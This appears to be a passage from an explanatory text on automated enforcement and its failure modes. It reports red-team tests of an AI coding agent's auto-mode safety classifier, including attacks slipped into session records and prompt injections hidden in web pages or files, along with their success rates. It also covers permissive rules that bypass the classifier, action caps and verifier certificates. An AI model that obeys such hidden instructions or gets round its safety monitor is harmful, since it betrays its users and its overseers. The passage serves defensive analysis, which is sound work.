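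Unusual behavior also doesn't reliably indicate an attack. On 17 October 2026, an automated system at Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest group, during nationwide demonstrations. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, which looked like bot traffic. Meta did not say who was running the tool, and there is no evidence of an attack.

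The account was publicly visible again after about 90 minutes, because the action was reversible and an automated review caught the mistake. But the group lost its main channel when it needed it most, which is when an attacker would want to trigger a suspension. Meta's first explanation, that the account had been posting or commenting too fast, was wrong. An operator may therefore need a day or more to learn what set off its system, and should not wait to find out before restoring an account.

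### Outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic had two outside groups attack Claude Code's auto mode in 2026. Each successful attack is a false positive, because the verdict that triggers the automatic action is "allow".

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier let them through. Anthropic studied the attacks that got through and then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks combined, the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

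The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new rate was 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

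Trajectory Labs tested the agent and the classifier together against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to try to take over the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar automatic review mode.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if attempts at the same scenario always ended the same way. It is safer to plan for 4%, but even at 0.4%, someone who hid an instruction where 10,000 agents would read it could take over about 40 of them.

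Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. An attacker who could practice on the current models and their classifier would probably find more effective attacks.

The result is also little evidence of what auto mode adds, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, leaving very few for the classifier to stop. With every safeguard of this kind switched off, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about 52% of the time (0.9991⁷²⁰).

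### Defenses and what they cost

An attacker can search for inputs that produce a favorable score, so some decisions should not depend on a score. Auto mode has fixed deny rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies. One category covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier is meant never to approve such an action, even if the user asks for it, and companies can add their own rules. These rules also block some legitimate work, so an engineer who needs to send code to a partner has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

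A fixed rule that *permits* an action is riskier, because an attacker will try to qualify for it. Microsoft's exempt file format had this flaw. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to let any program run. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones because they would let commands bypass the classifier.

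The platform could have a fixed rule that the system never automatically deletes a hospital's account. Criminals would then have a reason to hijack hospital accounts, so the system should still be able to hold posts from those accounts.

A cap on the number of actions limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent it. With a cap of 60 deletions a day, an attacker who could trigger deletions at will would still destroy 1,800 accounts in a 30-day month. Spammers could also use up the cap each morning by getting 60 worthless accounts deleted, which would protect their other accounts. With 575,000 accounts in storage, they could keep this up for 26 years. Holding the posts of any further suspicious accounts once the cap is reached would defeat this trick.

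Another defense is to judge cases on evidence that the attacker cannot write. Auto mode does this by not showing the classifier the files an agent has read, but hostile text in those files can still influence the commands the agent writes. Withholding information can also make the classifier less accurate, and it probably caused some of the errors in AmPermBench. Anthropic's later improvements partly avoid this tradeoff by giving the classifier facts from the system itself, such as whether a repository is public.

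When the platform must use evidence from outsiders, it can use signals that are expensive to fake. Suppose it suspends an account after 50 complaints, and fake accounts cost 10 cents each. Silencing a critic then costs $5. If the platform counts complaints only from people who have spent at least $20 on it, silencing the critic costs $1,000. That would deter a petty rival but perhaps not a government, and it would also exclude complaints from victims who have never bought anything. The platform could still send those complaints to a moderator without letting them trigger a suspension automatically.

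### What a neural-network verifier can prove

For some classifiers, engineers can prove that an attacker's small changes to an input will not alter the verdict. A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, one input and a range of changes, such as moving each number in an account's record by up to 0.05. A sound verifier returns "certified" only if no change within that range alters the network's verdict.

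Suppose a platform gives each account a score of 0.6a + 0.4b, where a and b are two measurements of the account, and deletes accounts that score above 0.9. A verifier certifies a deletion verdict only if changing each measurement by up to 0.05 cannot reverse it. If both measurements are 0.98, the score can fall only to 0.93, so the verifier certifies the verdict. If both are 0.93, the score could fall to 0.88, so the verifier cannot certify it.

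Networks with many layers are harder to verify. An online guide to neural-network verification explains that sound methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but the range may be too wide. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. If a network subtracts x from itself, the result is always 0, but when x can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer until the range crosses the threshold and the verifier returns "unknown". The verdict may still be stable, but the method could not prove it.

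A complete verifier always gives a definite answer, typically by splitting the range into smaller pieces and checking each one. Halving the range of each of 100 measurements produces 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, more than 10³⁰. Good methods can skip most of them, but the time needed can still grow exponentially. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out complete verification here, because a network of fixed size always finishes its calculation.

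Randomized smoothing works for larger networks. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. The certificate applies to this combined answer rather than to the original network's answer, and it holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%.

In 2026, exact verification is still practical only for small networks. Faster sound methods handle larger ones but often return "unknown". Certificates are therefore realistic for a compact classifier with numerical inputs, but not for a large language model that evaluates an agent's commands. A certificate covers only the stated range of inputs, and no small numerical range includes a spammer's rewritten message or new account. A certificate also does not show that the verdict was right, so a wrong verdict on a shopkeeper's account could be certified.

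The platform can apply the same idea without a verifier. If more complaints can raise the score but never lower it, engineers can recalculate the score with the number of complaints set to zero. If it is still above the deletion threshold, false complaints cannot have caused the verdict. If it drops below, the system should give an undecided verdict and send the account to a moderator. Some abusive accounts will stay up longer, because the only strong evidence against them is their victims' complaints.
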